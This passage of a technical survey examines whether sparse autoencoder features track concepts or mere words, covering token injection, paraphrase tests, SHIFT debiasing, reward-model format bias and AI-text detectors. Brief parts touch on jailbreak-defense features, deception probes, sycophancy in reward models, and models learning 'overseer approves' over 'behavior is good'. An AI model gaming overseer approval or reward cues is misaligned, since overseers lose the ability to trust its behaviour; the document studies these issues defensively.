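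Wang and colleagues also tested whether features could detect backtracking, in which a model abandons one approach and tries another. After they removed telltale words from the texts, the SAE trained on averages still detected 66 percent of cases, while two token-level SAEs each detected fewer than 5 percent. One explanation is that a token's activation contains much information about that word, which the SAE has to reconstruct with a limited number of features. Averaging over a passage reduces this word-specific information and preserves what the words have in common. If an SAE seems to have no usable feature for a concept, a researcher can try an SAE trained on longer passages before concluding that the model doesn't represent the concept.

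## How can one test whether a selected feature tracks the concept or a word?

A feature that separates two classes well may detect the concept or a word that tends to accompany it. A researcher can't tell which from the labeled texts, because most of them contain both or neither. To find out, the researcher needs new texts that contain one without the other.

Ma and colleagues made such texts for the features they had selected by comparing worked-out answers with general web text. They count a feature as a genuine reasoning feature only if it meets three requirements:

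1. It fires reliably on text that involves reasoning, and much less on other text.
2. It doesn't fire on text without reasoning that merely contains associated phrases, such as "therefore" or "let us consider".
3. It keeps firing when someone rewrites the reasoning in a different vocabulary and style without changing its logic.

Selecting features by Cohen's *d* checks only the first requirement. Ma and colleagues check the second by inserting words into text without reasoning, and the third by having a language model reword passages of reasoning. UNMASK edits text in a similar way, but measures the change in a classifier's prediction rather than in a single feature's activation.

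### Token injection

To find the words a feature responds to, Ma and colleagues average its strength over every occurrence of each token in the reasoning texts, then rank the tokens by this average. They rank pairs and triples of neighboring tokens the same way.

They then record the feature's highest activation on each of 500 passages of web text, and again after inserting a few of the top tokens. They try eight ways of doing this. Four of them use three single tokens, which go at the front, throughout the text, in place of random words, or into a list separated by commas. Two others insert two pairs or one triple at random positions. The remaining two add words that often precede the tokens, in case the feature needs some context. They measure each shift with Cohen's *d*, here the difference between the average activations with and without the inserted tokens, divided by the pooled standard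 deviation. The largest of the eight effects determines the feature's class:

| Class | Effect size | Chance that an injected passage scores higher |
|---|---|---|
| Token-driven | *d* of 0.8 or more | 71 percent or more |
| Partially token-driven | 0.5 to 0.8 | 64 to 71 percent |
| Weakly token-driven | 0.2 to 0.5 | 56 to 64 percent |
| Context-dependent | Below 0.2, or not significant | Below 56 percent |

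The last column compares a random injected passage with a random unaltered one, assuming both sets of activations follow bell curves of equal width.

As an illustration, take an invented feature that ranks first for toxic comments and fires most strongly on "idiot", "stupid" and "pathetic". Its activation averages 2 on harmless comments and 8 after a researcher inserts those words, with a pooled standard deviation of 5. Then *d* is (8 − 2)/5 = 1.2, and the feature is token-driven. The researcher also writes a harmless comment that contains an insult, and rewords a toxic comment so that it contains none:

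| Invented comment | Toxic? | Activation |
|---|---|---|
| "You are an idiot and nobody wants you here." | Yes | 38 |
| "Grandpa called himself an idiot for losing his glasses again." | No | 31 |
| "There is nothing between your ears, and we'd all be happier if you left." | Yes | 1 |

The feature fires on the harmless comment and barely responds to the reworded toxic one, so it tracks the insults and not the toxicity.

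### Most of the selected features respond to a few words

Ma and colleagues ran token injection in 22 configurations, which differ in model, layer, reasoning dataset or ranking score. They tested the top 100 features in each, except one, where only 78 features met the minimum scores. The 14 main configurations cover DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, a small model trained on the written reasoning of a larger one, and two sizes of Gemma 3. The reasoning texts came from either s1K-1.1, a set of 1,000 hard math problems, or a collection of about 6,000 questions on many subjects.

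In these 14 configurations, between 45 and 90 percent of the features responded to injection at least weakly, and the effects were often large. For Gemma-3-4B at layer 22 on the math problems, inserting a few tokens shifted the features by an average *d* of 1.41, which is larger than the average *d* of 0.89 for the same features between real reasoning and web text.

The results for Gemma-3-12B at layer 22 were less clear. Injection raised the mean activation from 417 to 550, close to the 558 measured on reasoning text, and Ma and colleagues take this as evidence that injection can reproduce the activations of real reasoning. But the median rose only from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text, so a few very large values probably account for most of the match in means. The two Gemma 2 models were less sensitive. Between 43 and 56 percent of their features responded, with average effects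 below 0.3. Their SAEs came from a different release, so the SAEs may explain the difference as much as the models do.

Choosing features by how often they fire did not yield more context-dependent ones. Of the 100 features that the smoothed frequency ratio selected for Gemma-3-4B at layer 22 on the math problems, 4 were context-dependent, compared with 10 under Cohen's *d* and 5 under ROC-AUC. The three lists overlap heavily, so they don't independently confirm one another, and the small differences between them may mean little. Still, the high rate of token-driven features in this configuration isn't specific to Cohen's *d*.

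A simpler check, which needs no new texts, is to compare the feature rankings from two datasets. A feature that detects reasoning in general should rank highly on both reasoning datasets. But for the Gemma 3 models, only 11 to 32 of the top 100 features on the math problems were also in the top 100 on the general questions. Many of the features must therefore respond to something more specific to one dataset, such as its subject matter or style.

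Another shortcut is to measure how much of a feature's total activation falls on its 30 strongest tokens, but this is a poor substitute for injection. Gemma-3-4B at layer 17 had the lowest average share of any main configuration on the math problems, about 40 percent, yet 90 percent of its features responded to inserted tokens. The share can be low because a feature fires on many different words, even when one of them is enough to activate it.

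### Searching for counterexamples

A context-dependent feature may still respond to a phrase or sentence structure that inserted tokens don't reproduce. Ma and colleagues therefore gave Gemini 3 Pro, a large language model, each feature's top tokens and some passages that strongly activated the feature, with its activation marked on every token. The model generated a hypothesis about what the feature detects and texts to test it.

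In each round, it wrote five passages that fit the hypothesized pattern but contain no reasoning, and five paraphrases of reasoning passages that avoid the pattern. Let *M* be the feature's highest activation on the original reasoning passages. A passage without reasoning counts as a false positive if its highest activation exceeds 0.5*M*. A paraphrase counts as a false negative if its highest activation stays below 0.05*M*. The search ended after three false positives and three false negatives had been found, or after ten rounds. Gemini 3 Pro then classified the feature using all the evidence.

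One feature in Gemma-3-4B fired on passages that set up simple arithmetic problems. Gemini 3 Pro generated the hypothesis that the feature detects the phrase "First, I need to", and wrote passages in which someone uses these words before wiping a table, unlocking a door or putting on a coat. All of them activated the feature strongly. The feature did not fire when Gemini reworded a problem about sharing nine cookies among three friends to remove the phrase, even though the problem still required division. Other features responded to openers like "Let's break down", to formal academic phrasing, or to "I" followed by "need" or "should".

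In the main configurations, 364 features were context-dependent. Ma and colleagues tested at most 20 per configuration, 248 in all, and found no genuine reasoning features. Gemini 3 Pro's confidence was high for 236 of these verdicts. They also found none in another 126 tests across the remaining eight configurations, which covered the four features left from the frequency-ratio selection.

Some of the counterexamples are debatable. One passage that supposedly contains no reasoning describes someone working out which board is the bottom of a bookshelf by looking for holes near the edge. That is a small inference, so a reasoning feature arguably should fire on it. One paraphrase is a single sentence saying that surrounding information helps AI systems interpret what users mean. It gives a conclusion without any steps, so a reasoning feature could reasonably stay inactive. The arithmetic examples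 are more convincing because the rewording clearly preserves the calculation. The same language model wrote the texts and judged the features, so a check by human readers would make the reported zero more credible.

The length of the passages may also have affected which features became candidates. Sixty-four tokens is only two or three sentences, which is enough to announce a plan but not for a long chain of inference. This may be one reason why so many of the selected features respond to opening phrases.

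### A small steering test

Ma and colleagues also amplified the three highest-ranked features of Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, one at a time, while the model answered test questions. They added each feature's direction to the activations at twice the feature's highest strength on the reasoning texts. The questions came from AIME 2024, which has 30 problems from an American high school math competition, and GPQA Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions.

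| Amplified feature | AIME 2024 accuracy | GPQA Diamond accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| None | 26.7% | 37.9% |
| Feature 1053 | 20.0% | 13.6% |
| Feature 0 | 10.0% | 20.2% |
| Feature 578 | 26.7% | 33.3% |

The fall from 37.9 to 13.6 percent is not minimal, although Ma and colleagues describe the effects as minimal changes or degradations. Two of the features pushed the model below the 25 percent or so expected from guessing among GPQA's four options. The model may often have failed to produce a usable answer, in which case the test shows mainly that the steering was too strong. On AIME, the fall from 26.7 to 20 percent is a difference of two problems.

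An improvement would not have shown that the features represent reasoning either. *I Have Covered All the Bases Here* (Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues, 2026) amplified features selected with a vocabulary of reasoning words, which raised benchmark performance by 2.2 percent and made the written reasoning 20.5 percent longer. A feature that only detects "wait" could have this effect if amplifying it makes the model write "wait" more often and then recheck its work.

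In *Measuring Semantic Abstractness of SAE Features via Nonlocality*, Lin, Sondhi and Qi (2026) amplified one of the features that Galichin and colleagues had selected, and the DeepSeek model's accuracy on a set of math problems rose from 86.5 to 90.4 percent. Amplifying a large random set of features raised it almost as much, to 90.1 percent. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) likewise distinguishes the finding that such features can change a model's written reasoning from the question of whether they should be labeled "reasoning".

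### Does taking the strongest of eight effects inflate the result?

Chance adds little to the totals, even though each feature is scored by its largest response across eight versions. With 500 passages in each condition, random variation moves *d* by about 0.06, so a feature that does not respond to the inserted words would reach 0.2 in any one version less than once in a thousand times. Across all eight versions, fewer than one such feature in a hundred should reach 0.2 by chance.

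The low threshold matters more. At a *d* of 0.2, the activations with and without the inserted words overlap almost completely, so it seems too strong to say that the words explain the feature. If only effects of at least 0.5 count, the share of features that respond in the 14 main configurations falls from 45–90 percent to 29–75 percent. That is still a large share, but it is less than half in four configurations.

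The choice of baseline is another weakness. Ma and colleagues compared the injected passages with unaltered ones, so some of the effect could come from the disruption of inserting any words. In the one configuration for which they give a breakdown, putting tokens at the front worked best for 69.7 percent of the features. Inserting random words at the same positions would show how much of the effect depends on the choice of words.

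### When the word is part of the concept

Inserting a word can also change what a text means. "Therefore" signals that one statement follows from another, so readers will look for an inference. Ma and colleagues acknowledge that wording can be a genuine part of how people express reasoning. But they worry that when a word and a concept usually occur together, a feature can separate the two classes by detecting the word alone. Their theorem about sparsity gives one reason to expect this.

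The problem is more serious for toxicity, because inserting "idiot" into a comment addressed to somebody may make the comment toxic, in which case a feature that fires is correct. Inserting "Muslim" into a harmless comment should leave it harmless, so a toxicity feature that fires there is responding to the word rather than to toxicity. Eisenstein drew the same distinction between "amazing" and "pizza" in restaurant reviews. Injection is a clear test only when the inserted words leave the correct label unchanged, so a researcher should check the labels of the altered texts before counting false positives.

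Paraphrasing avoids this difficulty, because a feature for toxicity should still respond to a cruel comment that has been reworded without insults. A feature that fires only on insults may still be useful to a classifier, but the classifier would need other features to catch toxic comments that contain none.

### How strict should the test be?

Ordinary detectors make mistakes, so few would pass a test that searches for three counterexamples of each kind. Even a fairly good feature can fail it. Ten rounds produce up to 50 paraphrases. If a feature has an independent 10 percent chance of failing on each of 50 paraphrases, there is an 89 percent chance that at least three will count against it.

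But most of the features failed too quickly for this to be the main explanation. Of the 153 features covered by Ma and colleagues' statistics, 47 needed only one round and another 68 needed two. To finish in one round, a feature must fail on at least three of five paraphrases, which would happen less than 1 percent of the time if its failure rate were 10 percent. The paraphrases were designed to avoid the pattern that each feature seemed to detect, though, so these failure rates don't measure how often the features would miss reasoning in ordinary text.

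Measuring how often a feature fails would answer that question better than finding a few failures. *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity* (2025) has a language model write texts similar to those that activate a feature, then scores the feature by the share of new texts that also activate it. Human readers check that the new texts resemble the originals.

Wang and colleagues used such shares to test whether features could detect backtracking without telltale words. They also ran the reverse test, on passages that kept the words but not the reasoning, such as "Please wait by the entrance". The backtracking feature from the SAE trained on passage averages had detected about two thirds of the cases without telltale words, and it mostly stayed inactive in the reverse test. It would probably still fail the search for counterexamples, since it misses a third of the cases, but it clearly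 tracks more than a word. A token-level SAE had done best on the original passages, so ordinary test texts would not have revealed the difference.

Scores also make it possible to compare imperfect features. Lin and colleagues measured how much of a feature's activation remains after a paraphrase and after shuffling the original words into a random order. For each text, the retained share is

*R* = (*z*_new − *z*_unrelated) / (*z*_original − *z*_unrelated)

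where *z*_new is the activation on the altered text and *z*_unrelated is the activation on an unrelated one. Suppose the original scores 10, the paraphrase 6, the shuffled words 8 and the unrelated text 2. The paraphrase then retains 50 percent of the activation and the shuffled words retain 75 percent, so the feature depends more on the words than on what they mean together. Lin and colleagues subtract the median for shuffled texts from the median for paraphrases. Among 96 features that they had also put through token injection, this difference tended to be lowest for the token-driven class and highest for the context-dependent one. The classes from the injection test are therefore informative about paraphrasing too, even though none of the context-dependent features that Ma and colleagues tested met the full standard.

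Lin and colleagues also propose a measure that doesn't require writing new texts. They calculate how strongly each earlier token influences a feature's activation, then compute the entropy of that influence. The entropy is zero if all the influence comes from one token and 7 bits if it is spread evenly over 128 tokens. In pairs of one context-dependent and one token-driven feature, the context-dependent feature had the higher entropy 73 to 84 percent of the time, depending on the layer and SAE. The measure can also reveal cues that aren't words. Lin and colleagues applied it to 25 features that another team's method selects as a defense against jailbreaks, which are prompts that disguise a harmful request. Of these features, 21 fired almost exclusively at the first position of the undisguised request, whatever the request was. High entropy doesn't prove that a feature detects the concept,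 since the feature could instead respond to a writing style spread over many words.

### Reasoning may be spread over many features

All of these tests examine one feature at a time. Ma and colleagues note that their results don't rule out features that respond partly to a word and partly to reasoning, or the possibility that the model spreads information about reasoning over many features or represents it nonlinearly. They tested only features selected by comparing the two kinds of text, so they could have missed a reasoning feature with a lower score. They argue that findings from such comparisons should be treated as hypotheses, but they don't claim to have proved that SAEs cannot represent reasoning.

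Sets of features may preserve meaning better than this record suggests. *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize* (2026) compares the features that are active in Gemma-3-27B on an English sentence and on a Russian paraphrase of it. The two sets overlap, which suggests that much of the meaning survives the change in language, script and wording. However, overlap between whole sets doesn't show that any single feature tracks a particular concept.

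For a text classifier, the combined output matters more than any one feature. A probe trained on 20 features could recognize toxicity across many wordings even if each feature responds to only a few. It could also combine 20 different cues and fail on the same texts as the individual features. Testing the finished classifier on the injected and reworded texts against their correct labels would show which is happening.

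## Can a person debias a classifier by switching off sparse features?

A person who can tell what a sparse feature responds to can also decide whether a classifier should use it. Marks and colleagues built a debiasing procedure on this decision, SHIFT (Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming). They posted it in 2024 and published the final version at ICLR, a machine learning conference, in 2025. They designed it for data like the ambiguous set, where the labels can't separate the concept from the cue. A person can separate them by noticing that a feature fires on "she" and knowing that a pronoun doesn't determine whether someone is a nurse.

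### How SHIFT works

SHIFT starts with a classifier trained on the ambiguous set and a collection of SAEs for the language model underneath it. It then has four steps:

1. Estimate how much each feature affects the classifier's accuracy, and keep the features with the largest effects.
2. Have a person inspect each of these features and judge whether it is relevant to the task.
3. Set the irrelevant features to zero whenever the model processes a text.
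4. Optionally, retrain the probe on the same ambiguous set, using activations from the edited model.

None of the steps needs labeled examples of female professors or male nurses. The inspection uses additional text, which is general and unlabeled. *SAEBench* (2025), a benchmark for SAEs, includes an automated version that replaces the person with a probe for the cue, so it needs labels for the cue.

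The first step is necessary because nobody could inspect every feature. Marks and colleagues had SAEs for Pythia-70M's embeddings (the vectors the model first looks up for each token) and for three points in each layer. Each dictionary has 32,768 entries, so the part of the model the classifier uses contains about half a million features. Switching them off one at a time and rerunning the model would also be very slow.

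Let *m*(*x*) = −log *C*(*y*|*x*) be the classifier's loss on a text *x* with the label *y*, and let *a* be a feature's strength. The exact effect of switching the feature off is

IE = *m*(*x* | *a* = 0) − *m*(*x*)

A positive effect means that the feature was helping the classifier predict the label. The cheapest estimate assumes that the loss changes at a constant rate as the feature weakens. It multiplies −*a* by the derivative ∂*m*/∂*a* at the feature's current strength, and a single backward pass through the model gives this derivative for all the features at once. Integrated gradients, the method that Marks and colleagues used, instead averages the derivative over *N* = 10 points between zero and the current strength:

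IE ≈ −*a* · (1/*N*) Σₖ ∂*m*/∂*a* evaluated at (*k*/*N*)*a*, for *k* = 0, 1, …, *N* − 1

Suppose a feature has a strength of 4 and is the only evidence in the text, so the classifier gives the correct label a probability of σ(4), or 98.2 percent. Switching the feature off lowers the probability to 50 percent and raises the loss by 0.68. The loss curve is almost flat at a strength of 4, so the single derivative gives an estimate of only 0.07. Integrated gradients gives 0.77, which is much closer. In practice, Marks and colleagues found that the single-derivative estimate was accurate for most features but too low in some of the earliest parts of the model, where integrated gradients was much more accurate.

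Marks and colleagues added up each feature's effects over all the tokens of a text, averaged the totals over texts, and kept the 67 features whose average effect exceeded a threshold in either direction. To interpret each feature, they looked at the passages that activated it most strongly and the words whose predicted probability changed most when they ablated it. Many of the 67 detect gendered pronouns or names, and a few respond to nursing or to science and academia. The researchers judged 55 irrelevant to profession and switched those off.

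Switching off feature *i* subtracts *f*ᵢ*v*ᵢ from the activation and leaves the rest unchanged, including the SAE's error term. Later layers then compute from the altered activation, so removing a pronoun feature early in the model also changes whatever they would have derived from it.

### Results on the biographies

Marks and colleagues tested SHIFT on Pythia-70M and on Gemma-2-2B, a larger open model. On Gemma-2-2B, they switched off 43 of 46 features. The figures below are percentages on the balanced set. The two rows marked "chosen with labels" are comparisons that used the balanced set's labels, instead of a person's judgment, to choose what to switch off.

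| Classifier | Pythia: profession | Pythia: gender | Pythia: worst group | Gemma: profession | Gemma: worst group |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9 | 87.4 | 24.4 | 67.7 | 18.2 |
| SHIFT | 88.5 | 54.0 | 76.0 | 76.0 | 50.0 |
| SHIFT with retraining | 93.1 | 52.0 | 89.0 | 95.0 | 92.9 |
| Random features off | 61.8 | 87.5 | 24.4 | 67.3 | 18.0 |
| Concept bottleneck | 83.3 | 60.1 | 67.7 | 90.2 | 86.7 |
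| Neurons off, chosen with labels | 75.5 | 73.2 | 41.5 | 65.1 | 5.6 |
| Features off, chosen with labels | 88.5 | 54.3 | 62.9 | 80.8 | 56.7 |
| Oracle (trained on balanced set) | 93.0 | 49.4 | 91.9 | 95.0 | 93.1 |

On Pythia, SHIFT removed most of the bias even without retraining. Together, the profession and gender figures imply that accuracy rose from about 24 to 84 percent on female professors and male nurses, and fell from about 99 to 92 percent on male professors and female nurses. Some drop was to be expected for the second pair, because the classifier lost a cue that had helped it classify them correctly.

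Retraining after SHIFT made the classifier less biased, whereas retraining brought the bias back in Orgad and colleagues' debiased classifier, whose activations still encoded gender. SHIFT changes the activations themselves, but it doesn't have to remove every trace of gender. It may be enough to make gender's contribution smaller than profession's, because a probe tends to rely on the larger difference.

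Retraining, the optional fourth step of SHIFT, mattered much more on Gemma. Before retraining, accuracy was about 77 percent for one pair of groups and 75 percent for the other, so the classifier had little gender bias left but made many mistakes on both. Marks and colleagues conclude that the ablation had damaged its performance. Retraining the probe on the ambiguous set repaired nearly all the damage, and the result almost matched the oracle.

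### Neurons, keywords and labels as alternatives

Switching off the same number of random features had almost no effect, so the improvement depends on which features are removed. Marks and colleagues also wanted to run SHIFT with individual neurons, but gave up because they couldn't tell what the neurons responded to. Human raters also found neurons harder to interpret. On a scale from 0 to 100, they gave the 30 neurons with the largest effects on the biography classifier an average interpretability score of 36.0, compared with 81.5 for the 30 most influential sparse features. The raters were machine learning researchers interested in AI safety, and Marks and colleagues note that ratings from a broader group would probably have varied more.

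They therefore gave the neuron baseline an advantage by using the balanced set to find the neurons most responsible for predicting gender. This still worked much worse than SHIFT, and on Gemma the resulting classifier was worse than the original. The neurons that carried information about gender also helped to identify professions, so removing them took away information about both.

Using labels to choose the sparse features gave results closer to the person's. On Pythia, this method matched the person's average accuracy, but its worst-group accuracy was 13 points lower. On Gemma, it did somewhat better than the person. Marks and colleagues treat these label-based choices as an approximate upper bound on what a person could achieve without retraining, although the person exceeded it in worst-group accuracy on Pythia.

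In the concept bottleneck, a person lists what the classifier should use, rather than what it shouldn't, as in SHIFT. Marks and colleagues chose 20 keywords, including "hospital", "triage", "tenure" and "sabbatical", and computed the model's activation for each. They then trained a probe using only each biography's 20 cosine similarities to these activations. This probe learned much less about gender than the original classifier and, on Gemma, easily beat SHIFT without retraining. SHIFT with retraining did better than the bottleneck on both models. But the bottleneck is much simpler and needs no SAE, so it is a reasonable choice for anyone who can describe the concept in a few words.

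Marks and colleagues write that SHIFT works even when nobody knows the unintended signal in advance. The experiment doesn't test this, because the people judging the features had built the gender signal into the data themselves. Their prior knowledge may have made little difference here, since anyone looking through the 67 features would have seen pronouns and names in many of them and noticed the problem.

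### Ten embedding features do most of the work

A 2025 critique repeated the Pythia experiment with only some of the 55 features. Ten of them belong to the SAE for the embeddings. The embedding of "she" is the same vector in every text, so an embedding feature can't respond to context and amounts to a weighted list of tokens.

| What is removed | Profession accuracy | Worst-group accuracy |
|---|---|---|
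| All 55 features | 88.5% | 76.0% |
| Only the 10 embedding features | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| Only the other 45 features | 84% | 58.5% |
| All 55 features, then retraining | 93.1% | 89.0% |
| Gendered words in the text, with a new probe at layer 1 | 93.7% | 89.2% |

Switching off the ten embedding features alone produced about nine tenths of SHIFT's improvement in both average and worst-group accuracy. Switching off the 45 later features instead also produced most of the improvement in average accuracy. The effects overlap because the later features respond partly to the same pronouns, and removing a pronoun from the embeddings also removes it from their input.

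The method in the last row of the table does not use SAEs. The critique's author deleted pronouns, possessives and gendered titles such as "Mrs." from the biographies, then trained an ordinary probe on the ambiguous set. This probe did as well as SHIFT with retraining, which is the fair comparison because both methods train a probe after removing the cue.

That probe used layer 1, though, and Marks and colleagues used layer 4. With gendered words deleted, a probe at layer 4 classified only 86.5 percent of professions correctly, compared with 93.1 percent for SHIFT at the same layer after retraining. Later layers may infer more about gender from the remaining text, since words such as "husband" still reveal it. Someone with only the ambiguous set would also have struggled to tell that layer 1 was better, because a probe that follows gender and one that follows profession both score well on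 that set. So SHIFT may have an advantage when the classifier has to use a later layer, but a gap on one small model isn't much evidence for it.

### What word deletion shows, and what it leaves open

The critique is mainly that professions in this dataset's biographies are so easy to recognize from individual words that the classifier hardly needs a language model. Using a different model, the author trained probes on only the average of each text's embeddings, which discards word order. A probe trained this way on balanced data was 89 percent accurate. One trained on the ambiguous set without gendered words reached 92.7 percent, though with a single random seed. An SAE whose features detected only particular tokens could therefore pass this test, so SHIFT's success on it doesn't show that the features represent the concepts of gender or profession.

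The critique doesn't show that SHIFT would fail on a harder problem, and its author says explicitly that the results don't make SHIFT a bad method. Deleting words is possible only when the cue consists of words a text can do without. Nobody can remove flattery or a confident tone from a text by deleting a list of tokens.

Word deletion also requires somebody to know the cue. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, argue that SAEs are more useful for finding unknown concepts than for acting on known ones. If they are right, SHIFT's inspection step may be more useful than its ablation step, because a person could use the features to find the cue and then remove it by whatever method works best. However, the biographies are an easy test of finding a cue. A simple ranking of words by their association with each label would almost certainly put "she"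 and "her" near the top, and a person could strike them from that list as Marks and colleagues struck features from theirs.

### When the dictionary lacks a feature for the cue

SHIFT can only remove what the SAE has learned to represent. In *Decoding Dark Matter*, Muhamed, Diab and Smith (2024) tried to improve its results by training the SAEs further on relevant text. They used five of the biographies to retrieve 8 million tokens of similar material from Pythia's training data. These specialized SAEs raised worst-group accuracy after ablation from 76.0 to 88.5 percent. Once the probe was retrained, there was little difference (89.5 percent against 89.0).

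The comparison probably overstates the benefit. Muhamed and colleagues chose features using gender labels on the balanced set, and chose how many to remove by checking profession accuracy on held-out data. But their figures for ordinary SAEs are identical to those Marks and colleagues got from human judgment. The 12.5-point gain may therefore come partly from how Muhamed and colleagues selected features.

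SHIFT's dependence on the dictionary is clearer in a second experiment, in which Muhamed and colleagues kept only the first 4,096 of the 32,768 entries in each ordinary SAE. SHIFT reached a worst-group accuracy of only 48.6 percent, or 57.1 percent with a retrained probe. The reduced dictionaries no longer had features for much of the gender information, so it stayed in the activations, where the retrained probe could still use it. When the researchers trained the reduced SAEs further on the retrieved text, worst-group accuracy with a retrained probe recovered to 88.5 percent.

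### What would a harder test require?

A harder test would use a cue that can't be removed by deleting a list of words. The concept should also depend on context, or a probe on averaged embeddings may solve the task. The people judging the features shouldn't know the cue in advance, and other methods should get the same information and the same amount of human effort. *Downstream applications as validation of interpretability* proposes validating a method in a similar way, by using it to solve a problem that nobody can solve without it, even if the problem is artificial.

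*Principles for picking practical interpretability projects* argues that standard machine learning is the better tool for any fault that is easy to detect from a model's behavior. Gender bias in the biographies is such a fault, because a few biographies of female professors are enough to expose it. SHIFT would be most valuable where nobody can collect such examples. Marks and colleagues mention one case, in which people train a model on easy tasks and then use it on tasks too hard for them to check. In the training data, "the overseer approves" and "the behavior is good" predict the same labels. On the harder tasks they may predict different labels, and nobody would be able to tell.

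Researchers can't measure success on a problem that nobody can check, so an experiment would have to imitate such a problem. The designer would keep a balanced set secret and use it only for scoring. The 2025 critique suggests two realistic candidate tasks: improving probes that detect deception, and separating sycophancy from correctness in a reward model.

### Removing format features from reward models

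A reward model scores a chatbot's responses in place of a human judge, and developers use the scores to train the chatbot. If the reward model gives higher scores to responses with headings and bold text, the chatbot learns to use that formatting whether or not its answers are right. In *SteerRM*, Sun, Yu and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this bias from six existing reward models by switching off sparse features.

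They had GPT-4.1 mini write 500 pairs of responses with the same words, one formatted in Markdown and the other in plain text. For each feature, they measured how much stronger it was on the formatted version, and they ranked features higher if this difference was large and consistent across pairs. They switched off the top ten before scoring new responses. They tested the method on RM-Bench, which measures whether a reward model prefers a correct response to an incorrect one. The incorrect response has the better formatting on the Hard split, the correct one does on the Easy split, and both have the same formatting on the Normal split.

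Averaged over the six models, accuracy rose from 46.2 to 53.5 percent on the Hard split, fell from 88.1 to 83.0 percent on the Easy split, and fell by one point on the Normal split. The loss on the Easy split is not a concern, because formatting had inflated the models' accuracy there. The gap between the Easy and Hard splits shrank from 42 to about 30 points. If formatting no longer mattered, accuracy on the two splits should be about the same, so these figures don't support Sun and colleagues' claim that suppressing the features eliminates format-based differences. Other differences in style, such as length, may account for some of the remaining gap.

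Sun and colleagues also tried subtracting the average difference between formatted and plain activations, without an SAE. Overall accuracy fell from about 70 percent to between 48 and 60 percent, and they conclude that sparse features are necessary. However, this alternative was crude because it subtracts the same vector from every response, including those without formatting. On one model it reversed the bias instead of removing it, with 20.8 percent accuracy on the Easy split and 81.5 percent on the Hard split. Removing only each activation's component along that direction would have been a fairer comparison.

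This application is more realistic than the biographies, but it doesn't test SHIFT, because Sun and colleagues knew the cue, created data to isolate it, and used a formula to choose the features. The cue also isn't much harder to remove from the text than the one in the biographies. The candidate features were concentrated in layers 1 to 3, and one of the selected features fires on the double asterisks that mark bold text. A developer could remove the same cue by stripping the markup from every response before scoring it.

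A feature judged irrelevant in one classifier may not be irrelevant in another. Sun and colleagues found ten features in a reward model called Skywork and switched them off in another called Tulu. Tulu's accuracy rose by 28 points on the Hard split but fell by 38 on the Easy split and 10 on the Normal split. The two models share the same architecture and probably represent formatting in similar ways, but Tulu seems to have relied on those features for more than formatting.

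Sycophancy is closer to the kind of cue a harder test needs. *BiasReducer* (2026) addresses it, along with length and confidence, by training particular entries of an SAE-like network to represent attributes its designers named in advance. This avoids searching a dictionary for the right feature, but it also removes the chance of finding a cue nobody had thought of.

Removing one cue can also increase a model's reliance on others. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) describes this problem for reward models, which often rely on several correlated cues that each carry some information about quality. When developers correct for length, the reliance is most likely to shift to sycophancy and expressed confidence. A test of SHIFT on a reward model should therefore measure the model's reliance on several cues before and after the ablation, including cues that nobody tried to remove. It should also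 cover cases where the ablated cue is relevant. *Reward Bias Substitution* cites two corrections for length that more than doubled the failure rate on prompts for which people preferred the longer response.

### Inspecting detectors of AI-written text

Detectors of AI-written text pose a different problem, because it isn't always clear what to remove. In *Building Auditable AI Text Detectors with Sparse Autoencoders*, Dugan, McDougall and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to recognize AI-written text and trained SAEs on its activations. A second language model described each feature, then used the description to predict how strongly the feature would fire on other texts. Dugan and colleagues kept only the features whose descriptions led to accurate predictions and trained an L1 probe on them.

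They applied this method to a collection of peer reviews from machine learning conferences, where their detectors made almost no mistakes. They suspected that the data contained spurious cues, and the most influential features were indeed very narrow:

| Description of the feature | Human reviews | AI reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Double colons after bold section headers | 11 | 54,293 |
| Opening square bracket in a list | 7 | 22,541 |
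| The word "thorough" | 9,606 | 79,708 |
| The word "seem" or "seems" used to express an opinion | 59,993 | 1,133 |
| Closing parenthesis followed by a period | 45,779 | 30 |

In the biographies, the meaning of "professor" is enough to rule out pronouns as evidence, but the meaning of "written by AI" doesn't rule out double colons. If a model uses them consistently, they are good evidence that it wrote a text, but they may be useless for detecting another model or for a review pasted as plain text. Dugan and colleagues mention other researchers' recommendation to remove all formatting features, but they disagree with a blanket rule and leave the decision to whoever runs the detector. Their own filter removes features that are hard to describe, whether or not they are relevant, so it would keep a spurious feature as long as its description was accurate.

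How much the filter lowered the F1 score depended on the SAE. On a broad test of AI-written text unlike the training data, the score stayed at 92.2 percent when the SAEs had been trained further on texts from the detection task. With general-purpose SAEs, it fell from 88.9 to 80.9 percent. A person who wants to inspect every feature a classifier uses may therefore have to accept a less accurate classifier.

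Inspection is also harder when nobody has narrowed the features down to a few dozen. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) calls manual interpretation infeasible for the number of features it extracts, and uses GPT-4o instead. Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built a tool that ranks features by how often a classifier is right or wrong on the texts that activate them. Five PhD students who work on interpretability each spent half an hour using it to study a classifier of news topics. They found the rankings helpful, but the tool showed only a few words around each activation, so they sometimes couldn't tell whether the classifier had made a mistake or the label was wrong. Some features had no clear meaning, and others did not activate when the students tried to trigger them with new text. Kerrigan and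 colleagues did not remove any features.

Descriptions written by a language model save time but can be too broad. Dugan and colleagues give the example of a feature that fires on "Tom" only when "Hello" comes before it. If every "Tom" in the data follows "Hello", the description will probably mention only "Tom", and the usual check won't reveal the error. In an informal test of some of their features, about half had almost perfectly accurate descriptions, and the rest were too broad to varying degrees. A person using SHIFT who switches off a feature described as "female pronouns" may therefore remove only the pronouns in certain contexts, and the classifier can still use the others.

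## How well does automated removal of spurious features work?

SHIFT requires human work for every classifier, so it is impractical for comparing hundreds of SAEs. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2024) introduced an automatic version, Spurious Correlation Removal (SCR), which later became one of the eight measures in *SAEBench*.

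### Ranking features with a probe for the cue

SCR has four steps:

1. Train a probe on an ambiguous set, such as the male professors and female nurses.
2. Train a second probe to detect the cue, here gender.
3. Rank the SAE's features by how much they contribute to the second probe, and switch off the top *n*.
4. Measure the first probe's accuracy on a balanced set.
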